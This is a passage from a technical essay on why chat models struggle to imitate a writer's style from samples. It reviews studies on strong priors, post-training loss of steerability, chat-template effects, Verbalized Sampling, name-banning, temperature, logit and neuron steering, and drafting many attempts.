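There are at least four possible explanations. Post-training may give a model such a strong tendency toward its default style that a few examples can't outweigh it. It may also weaken the model's ability to learn from examples. The chat format may lead the model to treat the examples as material to discuss instead of a text to continue. Finally, the task may be hard for any writer, because a few pages leave much of a style unspecified. All four could be true at once, but they predict different results when a user adds examples, drops the chat format or switches to a base model.

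### A strong prior

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes few-shot prompting as a kind of inference. In this account, each pretraining document has a hidden "concept" that stays the same throughout, such as being a series of short biographies, and a model has to infer that concept from the text so far to predict the next token well. If a prompt describes Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, then names Marie Curie, the model infers the pattern and continues with "Polish". Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows. In small models they trained on artificial text, accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples.

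For style, the concept is who is writing. Suppose there are only two candidates, the writer of the samples (w) and the house style (h). By Bayes' rule,

log odds of w after n samples = log prior odds of w + Σᵢ log(p(sampleᵢ | w) / p(sampleᵢ | h)).

Each term in the sum is the evidence from one sample, measured in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and three nats multiply them by about 20.

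Suppose each sample supplies 3 nats of evidence for the writer's style. Two samples then overturn prior odds of 1 to 100 against the writer, and seven overturn odds of 1 to a billion. If a tuned model extracts only 0.5 nats from each sample, overturning the billion-to-one odds takes 42 samples. The table gives the probability that the model assigns to the writer's style under these invented figures.

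| Samples | Prior odds 1 to 100, 3 nats each | 1 to a billion, 3 nats each | 1 to a billion, 0.5 nats each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 6% | under 0.001% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 57% | under 0.001% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 96% | under 0.001% |
| 42 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 57% |

If a strong prior is the only obstacle, each sample still adds its full evidence, so the log odds should rise steadily and a long enough prompt should always override the default. Even then, the probability rises unevenly. In the middle column, it barely moves for six samples and then switches almost completely over the next two.

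In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found this S-shaped curve in small instruction-tuned models. Their prompts contained up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions in character, for example as someone who believes life has no meaning. The probability of answering the next question in character stayed low at first, then rose sharply and levelled off.

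Each additional example also supplied less evidence than the one before. The total evidence grew as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent below 1. If that exponent were one half and the first example were worth 3 nats, overturning odds of a billion to one would take 48 examples, instead of the seven needed if every example were worth 3 nats. A user who tries five examples and sees no change therefore can't conclude that examples never work. But Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours that models could pick up within 128 examples, and each answer was a single word, so prose style may not follow the same curve.

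Preference training can create a strong prior for the house style. At its optimum, training multiplies the odds of that style by exp(d/β), where d is the style's reward advantage. If raters give the house style the same advantage whatever samples the prompt contains, its log-odds shift by a fixed d/β nats, and each sample supplies as much evidence as it did before training. At β = 0.1, multiplying the odds by a billion requires a reward advantage of about 2.1, which corresponds to raters choosing the house style 89% of the time.

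In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the prior separately from the evidence by fitting a formula with one parameter for the prior and another for how quickly a model learns from examples. In small models trained on artificial sequences, light fine-tuning mainly shifted the prior, while DPO also changed what the models had learned about each kind of sequence.

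They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on behaviours that post-training discourages. The tuned version started with a lower prior, but its estimated probability of these behaviours still rose to its ceiling as examples accumulated, as would be expected with a strong prior. The fitted values call for some caution because formulas without a Bayesian interpretation matched the data about equally well.

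Prose should supply far more than 3 nats per sample, which is a problem for this explanation. If each token were on average only 5% more probable under the writer's style than under the house style, a 500-word passage of roughly 650 tokens would supply about 32 nats, enough by itself to overturn odds of a billion to one. Yet a prompt with 17 of Whitman's poems moved only about a quarter of GPT-4's imitations away from rhymed, regular verse. Either the prior was extremely strong or GPT-4 used only a small part of the evidence.

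The results for everyday authors also don't fit the explanation that a strong prior outweighs the samples. Wang and colleagues found that five samples improved scores over none, but scores hardly changed between two and ten. With a strong prior, the first few samples should have little effect and later ones a large effect. The model seems instead to have already learned what it can from the first few samples, though this evidence isn't decisive because the early gain may have come partly from names and topics in the samples.

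### A weaker ability to use the samples

Sorensen and colleagues tested directly whether post-training impairs learning from examples. They assembled more than 90 tasks in which a model has to adjust to information in the prompt. In some, it predicts one person's answers to a survey from their earlier answers. In others, it continues a set of similar texts, such as poems in a particular format, or predicts the next draw from an unknown distribution of numbers. Their main measure is the loss on each new output,

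−log p(yₖ | z, y₀, …, yₖ₋₁),

where z is a description of the task and the earlier outputs serve as examples. The loss falls as the model gives the true next output a higher probability. They averaged it over different numbers of examples.

They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. On free-text tasks, the tuned version had a higher loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and a lower loss in two. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, its accuracy was significantly lower in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in seven. But on eight ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, the tuned version was more accurate in eight of 24 comparisons and less accurate in two.

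The chat format can't fully explain this result. Sorensen and colleagues tried each tuned model with two chat-style prompts and with the plain prompt they gave the base models, then used the results from whichever prompt worked best.

The result is also compatible with a strong prior, which Sorensen and colleagues list first among their possible causes. The loss is averaged over different numbers of examples, so a model that starts with worse predictions can score the same as one that learns less from each example. Comparing how quickly the loss falls as examples are added would help distinguish these two cases.

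Their remedy, *Spectrum Tuning*, fine-tunes a base model on tasks of this kind. Each training text contains many outputs from the same source in random order, usually after a description, and the loss counts only the outputs. The model minimizes its expected loss on the first output by spreading its probability over everything that fits the description, and on later outputs by adjusting to the earlier ones.

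The table gives average losses, relative to the standard version of Spectrum Tuning, on tasks from sources not in the training data. Lower is better.

| Model | Loss, multiple choice | Loss, free text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 2.62 | 1.30 |
| Base model after Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction-tuned model after Spectrum Tuning | 1.08 | 1.05 |
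| Base model after training on tasks with one right answer | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Applying Spectrum Tuning to an instruction-tuned model removed most of its excess loss. The training used about 39,000 sequences, so the effect of ordinary post-training on the ability was fairly easy to undo.

Much of the multiple-choice gap comes from overconfidence. The base and tuned models had nearly the same average accuracy on these tasks, but two of the three tuned models put far too much probability on wrong answers. The last row is evidence against another suggested cause, that post-training focuses too heavily on tasks with one correct answer. Light training on such tasks left the base model almost as steerable as Spectrum Tuning did. However, that training used only about 3,900 sequences, and real post-training is much heavier.

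Spectrum Tuning also made the models' default output more varied. Sorensen and colleagues tested models on 22 open-ended tasks with checkable answers and counted the different valid answers in 100 attempts. Without examples, Gemma produced 40.5 on average after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 6.2 for the standard instruction-tuned version. For Llama, the figures were 37.4 and 24.0. But the Spectrum-tuned models did worse than ordinary chat models on general benchmarks and often ignored precise requirements such as "in five words". The tests of steerability limited prompts to 1,024 tokens, too few for several pages of someone's prose.

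Dierking and colleagues deliberately caused steerability loss, which gives clearer evidence of cause than comparing released models. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep the itinerary flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite ends of a cultural value. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, making 12 copies. They did this with SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and with RLHF on Llama 3.1.

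They then tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, topics they had left out of training. They used a neutral prompt to measure each copy's default. In a second prompt, they described one end of the value as a principle and instructed the copy to follow it. They counted a question as steerable only if the copy complied for both ends.

The default changed first. With SFT, the copies gave the trained answer to nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the training data, while steerability started high and declined more slowly. In RLHF and DPO, steerability fell further when the KL penalty was weaker. When steering failed, the models chose the trained answer regardless of which principle the prompt specified.

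Dierking and colleagues tested whether such a model fails to identify the answer that fits the requested principle, or identifies it but does not give it. They described a principle to the model and asked which of the two answers expressed it. A question counted as recognised if the model was right for both ends. Recognition often fell at nearly the same rate as steerability, and the model failed this test on most of the questions where steering failed. On a smaller set, the model recognised both answers but still did not follow the instruction.

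They then trained the fully trained copies of Llama, whose scores on both tests were close to zero, on recognition questions alone. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability both exceeded 90% on new questions, while the trained default mostly remained. This is good evidence that developers can restore steerability without giving up a chosen default. It is weaker evidence that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so training on one may carry over directly to the other.

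The scores near zero also suggest that "can't" is too strong, and that the result is closer to a very strong prior than to a lost ability. A model that guessed at random would pick the right answer for both ends about 25% of the time. To score near zero, it must be consistently wrong about one end. This would happen if it had learned to pick the trained answer to any two-option question, even a question about which answer expresses the other principle. Such a habit would lower both scores without erasing any knowledge, and a little further training could easily break it.

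Another weakness of the multiple-choice scores is that they compare the probabilities of the letters A and B, which together received less than 40% of the model's probability in most of the RLHF runs and almost none in three SFT runs. Free-form answers avoid this problem. Steerability also declined in free-form answers, but later, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

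These experiments used explicit instructions about cultural values and no writing samples. Prose style also involves many choices at once, rather than a choice between two poles. Still, the experiments show that one-sided training can make a model harder to steer as well as change its default, which makes a similar effect on style more plausible.

Post-training can also teach a model to discount certain kinds of information in a prompt. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) gave models short false statements that contradicted what they had learned in training. In three model families, the instruction-tuned version accepted the false statement less often than the base version. This difference was specific to brief, unsupported claims, which are reasonable to distrust. A writing sample contains no such claim, so the finding gives little reason to think chat models disregard prompts in general.

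### Samples inside a chat

In an ordinary document, the same author usually writes the next paragraph. In a chat, the samples appear in the user's message, but the assistant writes what comes next. A model could therefore infer the writer's style perfectly and still predict that the assistant will reply in its own style.

The Bayesian account can include this effect. The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that the separator between examples is not much more likely under one concept than another. A line break may satisfy this condition, but the marker that opens the assistant's turn probably doesn't, because in post-training the text after it is nearly always in an assistant's style. If so, the marker is strong evidence for the house style, and it comes after all the examples.

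Typical prompts add to this by presenting the samples as reference material. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, for example, prompts GPT-4o to rewrite one text using snippets of an author's work "to guide the adaptation". The model has to preserve the meaning of the first text and return only the new version. A model could do this editing job competently in its default style with a few borrowed phrases.

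In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) measured how much the chat format narrows a model's output. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests both in the full chat template, with its special markers, and as bare instructions. The table shows the mean distance between the embeddings of ten answers to the same request, for two sets of story prompts.

| Model | WritingPrompts, template | WritingPrompts, bare | ROCStories, template | ROCStories, bare |
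|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT only) | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Removing the template made stories more varied in every case, but the effect was less consistent outside fiction. Qwen's news topics and book recommendations, for instance, were slightly more varied with the template.

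Yun and colleagues also tested two intermediate formats. One replaced the special markers with meaningless ones in the same positions, and the other used only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both generally produced less variety than the bare instruction, so the appearance of a conversation seems to matter as well as the exact markers. Asking for creativity inside the template helped little with stories. In one test on WritingPrompts, it raised the score from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 for the bare instruction. The template also reduced how much variety a higher temperature added.

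Some of the variety from bare prompts may be errors, because these prompts lack the format the model learned in fine-tuning. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 3B model with the template and found that removing the template lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 39% to 24%. A reward model also scored the answers written with the template higher.

Another version of the model, fine-tuned on bare instructions from the start, had no such mismatch, so it helps to separate the two effects. On WritingPrompts, it kept about 80% of the extra variety that came from dropping the template, but on ROCStories it kept only about 30%. The template therefore does narrow the output, but the bare-prompt scores overstate the effect.

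*The Price of Format* measures variety using prompts that contain no writing samples, so it does not show that the template weakens imitation. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) provides more relevant evidence. It tested whether models could retrieve a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Most instruction-tuned models made more errors than their base versions when the chat template was used, but the errors fell sharply when it was removed, in some cases below the base model's. The ability had evidently survived fine-tuning, but the template interfered with it.

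The researchers also found that the template reduced the model's attention to the user's text. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. When they increased that attention in Llama 2 13B, recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, still short of the 95.8% it reached without the template. They suspect that SFT teaches this bias because a model can answer many of the training questions from what it has already learned, and examples that depend heavily on the user's text were rare in the open datasets they examined. Requests to imitate an unknown person's samples are probably rarer still. But retrieving a sentence is much easier than reproducing a style, and the gap in this example was small.

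The position of the samples may matter too. Bigelow and colleagues put theirs in the assistant's earlier turns, where they looked like the model's own previous answers, and the models eventually followed them. People who ask for an imitation usually paste the samples into their own message. Testing the same prose samples in both positions would be a simple way to check whether position matters.

### What a few samples leave open

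Some failures would occur even if the model drew every valid inference from the samples. Suppose a writer uses a favourite phrase at random intervals, on average once every 2,000 words. A 2,000-word sample then has a 37% chance of not containing it. If another phrase appears once, the sample doesn't establish whether it is a habit or an accident.

The topic of the examples adds to the ambiguity. Three emails about a budget may be terse because their author is terse or because most people write about budgets that way. An imitator asked to write a condolence letter based on those emails can't tell which features to keep. Samples on varied subjects help because the features they share are more likely to come from the writer.

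The theory of Xie and colleagues has a related limit. Their main result requires that the model learned the right concept in pretraining and that this concept is sufficiently distinct from the others it learned. A private person's exact writing style may meet neither condition. The model might then imitate a familiar style, such as that of a chatty product reviewer, that fits the samples reasonably well but differs from the person's own.

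Short samples contain a lot of information about their author. Gupta and Ishihara tested six embedding models on pairs of Amazon reviews of about 700 words each. The best model placed two reviews by the same person, on different kinds of product, closer together than two by different people about 96% of the time. Imitating a writer is harder than recognising one, because a few distinctive habits can be enough for recognition, while a convincing imitation has to get many features right at once.

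Comparing an imitation with the author's own new writing is therefore too strict a test, because authors know far more about their habits than the samples show. A fairer test would compare the chat model with a skilled human imitator who is given the same samples and the same content summary. If the human scored no better, the samples would probably contain too little information for a better imitation. The studies of bloggers and reviewers don't include this comparison.

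Another test is to give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same samples. When both versions of Llama 3.1 continued the same postwar poems, the base version rhymed far less. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, a base version of Llama 3.1 also came closest overall to human writing. Task difficulty can't explain a gap between two models that continue the same text, though it could still explain why both fall short of a particular author. Poems and broad measures of human-likeness are weak evidence of how well either version would imitate one blogger.

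A fuller experiment would vary the number of samples, the format and the imitator. Each explanation, taken alone, predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Many more samples | Same samples, no chat format | Base model | Skilled human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Large gain, perhaps sudden | Little change | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Weaker use of samples | Small gain | Little change | Succeeds | Succeeds |
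| Chat format | Small gain | Large gain | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Too little information | Gradual gain | Little change | Also fails | Also fails |

The first two rows are the hardest to distinguish, because no one can keep adding samples indefinitely. A method from authorship research could help. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) uses the probabilities that base models assign to a text, given one example, to work out who wrote it. The same idea could measure how much evidence a model takes from a sample:

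evidence = log p(new text | sample by its author) − log p(new text | sample by someone else).

A general preference for the house style lowers both terms, so its effect should largely cancel for a long text. If a tuned model tested without the chat format scored as high as its base version, it would still be learning as much from each sample, and a strong prior or the chat format would better explain the failure to override the default. A much lower score would mean that post-training had weakened the model's use of the samples. The new text would need to be on a different subject from both samples, or shared topics would raise the score as well as shared style.

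## What can prompting, sampling and steering recover without retraining?

A user who can't retrain a chat model can still change the prompt, the sampling settings or the number of drafts. With an open model, they can also change the computation that produces each token. These methods are much better at making the output varied than at bringing it closer to a particular writer's style.

### Names, descriptions and samples

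A prompt can specify a style by naming a writer, describing the writing or supplying samples. Naming a writer takes the least effort, but it works only if the model encountered the writer's work in training. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tested naming on TinyLlama, which has only 1.1 billion parameters. Ahmed counted which words follow which in an English translation of *Don Quixote*, then used the counts to calculate a text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its word sequences would be in that book. Telling TinyLlama to write in the style of Cervantes lowered the perplexity of its output by 76.7%. Some of the drop may reflect subject matter, because a story about knights and squires will share word sequences with the book whatever its style.

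If the model doesn't know a writer, the prompt can describe the writer's style or include samples of it. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, using emails and essays by ten students and news articles by ten journalists, with seven samples from each person. For each comparison, GPT-4o read five samples of the author's writing and judged whether the imitation or a new text by the author matched them better. A perfect imitation would win about 50% of the time.

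| Prompt | GPT-4o, students | GPT-4o, journalists | Claude 3 Sonnet, students | Claude 3 Sonnet, journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 2.5% | 6% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Written instructions, no samples | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Samples | 21% | 25.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Samples, with style analysis first | 12% | 21.5% | 44% | 51% |
| Trial-Error-Explain | 31% | 28% | 54.5% | 57% |

Showing the model writing samples worked far better than giving it written instructions. An automatic method generated the instructions by repeatedly rewriting its own prompt to raise a style-similarity score, but it ended up producing generic advice such as "simple sentence structures, and easy vocabulary". Asking the model to analyse the samples before writing did not help consistently.

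*Trial-Error-Explain* builds a longer prompt in advance. The model attempts a task for which it has a real answer from the author being imitated, then compares the two and explains how the styles differ. If the attempt falls short, the method adds it to the prompt, labelled as a failure, along with the explanation. This repeats for several rounds, and the final prompt also includes the author's samples.

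The explanations account for most of the gain. Without them, GPT-4o's score on the students fell from 31% to 23.5%, close to the 21% it got from samples alone. The full method also reduced some habits of the house style. GPT-4o used "additionally" and "therefore" less often, and "honestly" and "so why" more often.

Claude 3 Sonnet's scores above 50% don't mean that it wrote more like the students than they did. The judge's samples came from the set in the model's prompt, so reusing phrases from them could raise the score. Cho and colleagues also kept only the students whose writing the judge identified most reliably. In preliminary tests, the method worked poorly on smaller models, whose output still resembled the attempts labelled as failures.

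Written descriptions of a style may fail because they describe it poorly. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, trained a small network to produce better ones. They had three models answer online questions while following various combinations of 1,010 style instructions, such as "Use all caps for emphasis", which gave them 1.8 million answers with known instructions. From these, the network learned to turn an answer's style embedding into a description that would produce that style.

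They then applied it to answers that people had written. Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, wrote new answers from the descriptions. These were closer to the human style than answers from prompts that showed Ministral the text itself, with a reported 26.1% improvement in distance. The result held under two other style embeddings, so it doesn't depend on the one used in training.

This fits the idea that chat models follow an explicit instruction about style better than they infer one from a sample. When asked directly to describe a text's style, Ministral gave descriptions that matched the true instructions less closely than instructions drawn at random from the dataset did. But all the texts were answers to online questions, where a few features may account for most of the variation. Descriptions written by hand have helped less. Gupta and Ishihara found that explicit guidance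 on style changed the average distance from the target reviewer by less than 0.02 for five of six models, and increased it by 0.085 for Grok.

Users can also supply the opening words of the text they want, as Wang and colleagues did in one version of their prompt.

### Forbidding the usual choices

People who are tired of Elara often tell the model not to use her name. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested what happens next, using 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. Its measure is the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. If name i belongs to cᵢ of N characters, this is

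Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

For example, if four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six all have different names, the result is 12/90, or 13%.

The researchers distinguished between repeating names the model already overused and repeating other names. One method banned the model's 20 most common names in the prompt. In another, a reviewing model checked a database and requested changes when a name became too frequent. A third, *speculative naming*, had the model write the story with placeholders and then propose five sets of names, each with a probability. A program rejected any set with a name that was already too common and picked the most probable remaining set.

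| Method | Repetition of old favourites | Repetition of other names | Total | English names found in a US register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 52% |
| Ban on 20 names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 20% |
| Reviewing model | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 38% |
| Speculative naming | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 44% |

Banning names cut total repetition by more than three quarters, and only about a sixth of what the ban removed came back in other names. The study's conclusion that a ban displaces repetition rather than removing it is therefore too strong.

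The larger problem was that the models started inventing names. In German, the share of names found in an official register fell from 43% to 9%. Gemma started using the name Hemlock. Llama 3.3 had rarely named its characters, but when given a list of forbidden names, it began naming characters and called 78 of them Zorvath. Its repetition rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

A vaguer request to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect, and repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models. Such a request gives little usable guidance to a model that can't identify which of its names are clichés or has no record of its other stories.

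Speculative naming did best, but it used 3.3 times as many tokens. A version that kept the five proposals but dropped the penalty for common names still reduced repetition by 89%, so most of the benefit did not depend on the penalty. Better names did not make the stories different. A milder version of the method lowered the average similarity between stories by only 0.013. Similarly, models told to differ from earlier stories still wrote plots like those of other models.

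### Why raising the temperature does so little

If one option is r times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is r^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. The table shows how this affects the less likely of two options.

| Temperature | Starts at 30% | Starts at 1% | Starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 40% | 9.1% | 3.1% |

If a model at temperature 1 gives 99% of its probability to a word that leads into a rhymed quatrain and 1% to a word that leads into free verse, it will still produce the quatrain about 91% of the time at temperature 2. Free verse would reach 25% at a temperature of about 4.2.

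A real vocabulary has many thousands of other tokens. At that setting, a nonsensical token that was a million times less likely than the most likely word becomes only 27 times less likely. If there are a thousand such tokens, the model will draw one of them far more often than either sensible word.

Top-p and min-p sampling remove unlikely tokens, so they can make a high temperature safer but cannot add options. Min-p discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. If that fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 99%, min-p discards every token below 9.9%, including any that would begin a free-verse poem.

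Even if sampling moves a strongly tuned model away from its usual form, the model can soon return to it, as text-davinci-002 did. Temperature remains useful when several options already have substantial probability, which happens more often before preference training than after it.

### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who attribute much of mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar text, propose a remedy that needs only a prompt. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the user asks the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. The published prompt is for five responses sampled at random, either from the full distribution or from its tails, where every response has a probability below 0.10. The actual request, such as a short story about a bear, follows these instructions.

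In one example, a model was asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". Three ordinary attempts all opened with a character named Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing behind the turntables.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 100 poems to continue, 100 stories to continue and 100 joke topics, taking 30 answers to each from models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. By embedding distance, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from a direct request. People also rated the variety of pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

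| | Direct request | Plain request for several | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for several at once produced 93% of the improvement seen with Verbalized Sampling. Asking for several at once produced about a third of the improvement for poems and almost none for stories, so Verbalized Sampling seems to have added something for longer writing. These ratings covered only ten topics per task.

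Verbalized Sampling also recovered some of the variety that post-training had removed. On the poem task, the base model behind Tülu 3 70B scored 45.4% for semantic diversity. Direct requests scored 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while Verbalized Sampling stayed at around 30% throughout. Some of the base model's diversity may come from incoherent text, so it is uncertain what share of the useful variety was recovered.

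Asking for answers with lower probabilities made them more varied, so users can adjust the variety through the prompt. The gain persisted at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Quality, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell somewhat with the standard prompt, though less for larger models.

#### Does the model report its own distribution?

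Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests. A request for one joke therefore gets the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes gets a distribution, which should resemble the one the model learned in pretraining.

Their best evidence comes from a test on US states. They had Claude 4 Sonnet list states with probabilities, averaged the probabilities over ten trials, and compared them with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large public collection of pretraining text. The two distributions were close, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When asked directly for a state, the model mostly named California and Texas.

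States are an easy case because there are only 50 and a model can learn which ones people mention most. Nobody can check a stated probability of 0.08 for a story about a dying star in the same way. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a study by Wang and Stengel-Eskin in which models' confidence figures for several candidate answers often added up to more than 1. It also cites work by Meister and colleagues in which opinion distributions that models stated in words were closer to those of real populations than distributions calculated from token probabilities. Stated numbers can therefore be informative without being accurate probabilities.

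Much of the gain has a simpler explanation. When a model writes five stories in one response, it can avoid repeating the earlier ones because they are in its context, which isn't possible with separate requests. A plain list did nearly as well for jokes but not for stories, so this explains only the gain on jokes. The numbers may not be responsible for the rest, because the published prompt also tells the model to sample at random and can ask for unlikely answers.

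#### A less favourable test

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left Verbalized Sampling out of its main experiments because the method did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. The table shows the share of all valid answers that the models gave to a set of simple questions when allowed up to 100 answers.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, in the user's prompt | 92.4% | 92.8% |
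| All answers with probabilities, in the user's prompt | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| All answers, in the system prompt | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| Original Verbalized Sampling, in the system prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

In the first row, the original method does worse than the plain request, mainly because its instruction is in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions. Moving the plain request there from the user's message lowered the score by 9 points for Llama and 16 for GPT-4o. Adding probabilities changed the score by between −6 and +6 points. A user who wants a complete list can probably leave the probabilities out.

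This doesn't contradict the results for stories, which have no complete list. Speculative naming also offers some independent support. It uses the same kind of request and greatly reduced repetition, although the researchers did not test it without the probabilities.

All these tests measure variety, but five different stories may still share the same sentence rhythm. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their method brings a text closer to a given author's style.

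### Changing the computation

With an open model, it is possible to alter a token's score just before sampling. Ahmed tried this as an alternative to naming Cervantes. The method adds a term to the score zᵢ of each token i:

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + λ Σₙ wₙ log Pₙ(i | context),

where Pₙ is how often the token follows the preceding words in the target text, for runs of one, two or three tokens, wₙ is a weight, and λ sets the strength.

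It worked only with *Don Quixote* as the target and λ = 0.1, where perplexity under the book's word counts fell by 24.7%, less than a third of the improvement from naming Cervantes. Stronger settings made the text less like the book and eventually incoherent. With news headlines and research abstracts as targets, every setting made the match worse.

The formula may explain this. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the added term can only lower a score. Ahmed applies it only to tokens that occur in the target text's tables for that context and leaves all others unchanged. At λ = 1, a token that follows the previous two in 10% of cases loses about 1.4 from the three-token term alone, while a token that never follows them loses nothing. As described, the method therefore penalises the author's own word sequences. This fits Ahmed's results for the news headlines, where the share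 of tokens from the target's common vocabulary fell from 83% to 45% at high strength. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against steering scores in general.

Another approach changes the activity of individual neurons, the units whose outputs a network combines at each layer. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, ran Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and a GPT-4 imitation of it through GPT-2 Medium, and identified the neurons whose activity differed most between the two. Enkhbayar then took the 20 neurons in each layer that were most strongly associated with Melville's text and multiplied their output by 2.5 as GPT-2 Medium generated text.

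Steering moved the surface of the text towards a profile of Melville's style, as intended. Average word length fell from 5.2 letters to 4.6, sentences grew from 18 words to 22, and semicolons became about 60% more frequent. But the test used only three prompts, all taken from *Bartleby*. In the published sample, the unsteered model continues the opening almost word for word as Melville wrote it, while the steered versions depart from his text.

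Switching off 50 of the neurons that best distinguished the two texts raised the literary style score from 0.793 to 0.997, so neurons that respond to literary prose evidently don't always help to produce it. The size of these effects is hard to trust, because the paper gives the largest difference between the texts as 1.4 standard deviations in its abstract and 3.12 in its tables. GPT-2 is also a base model, so the experiment doesn't test whether neuron steering can overcome a chat model's house style.

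### Writing many drafts

A user can also generate many drafts and keep one in the wanted style. This works only if at least one draft is in that style and someone recognises it. If each draft has an independent probability p of being in the wanted style, the probability that at least one of n drafts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When GPT-4 had 17 of Whitman's poems in its prompt, about a quarter of its imitations were not in the rhymed style, and at that rate ten drafts would include at least one such poem 94% of the time. If p is 1%, ten drafts include a success only 10% of the time, and a hundred drafts only 63%.

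*Human Perception at a Red Light* (Gwern, 2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which models also criticise and revise the drafts. Gwern, who has long experimented with poetry by language models, began with a free-verse poem by K. A. Hays about a child playing a street piano near a driver at a red light. Gwern asked GPT-5.4 Pro to plan ten revisions aimed at different effects, revise each one repeatedly, rate them from one to five stars and show the best three. Three other models, from Moonshot, Anthropic and Google, criticised these three revisions, and GPT-5.4 Pro considered at least ten possible improvements to each before revising again.

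The finalists were a sonnet, an alliterative poem and a "split-screen" poem that alternates a car's machine reports with the driver's perceptions. GPT's first critique of Hays had advised strengthening the poem "without turning it into a sonnet", so choosing a sonnet looks like a pull towards familiar forms. GPT-5.4 Pro rated the final sonnet about as highly as the split-screen poem, but Gwern thought the sonnet was routine and the split-screen poem clearly better. This suggests that a model choosing among its own drafts may return to the default that the extra drafts were meant to avoid.

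Gwern preferred the final split-screen poem to Hays's original but called the results "good, but not memorable". Gwern thinks formal constraints improve the weakest machine poetry but not the best, because revision improves lines while leaving the premise unchanged. The split-screen poem, for example, follows the original from the red light to the driver's departure and ends just as tidily. Gwern usually tries to fix this by first adding unrelated material to the prompt, such as medieval bestiaries or patents for thermal imaging, so that the model has more to work from than its first idea.

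Gwern, an experienced user, judged only one set of poems and knew which ones the model had written. Gwern also didn't compare the results with the same number of drafts made without the critiques, or with the outside material added, so we can't tell from this account which step helped.

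## What does a base model recover, and at what cost?

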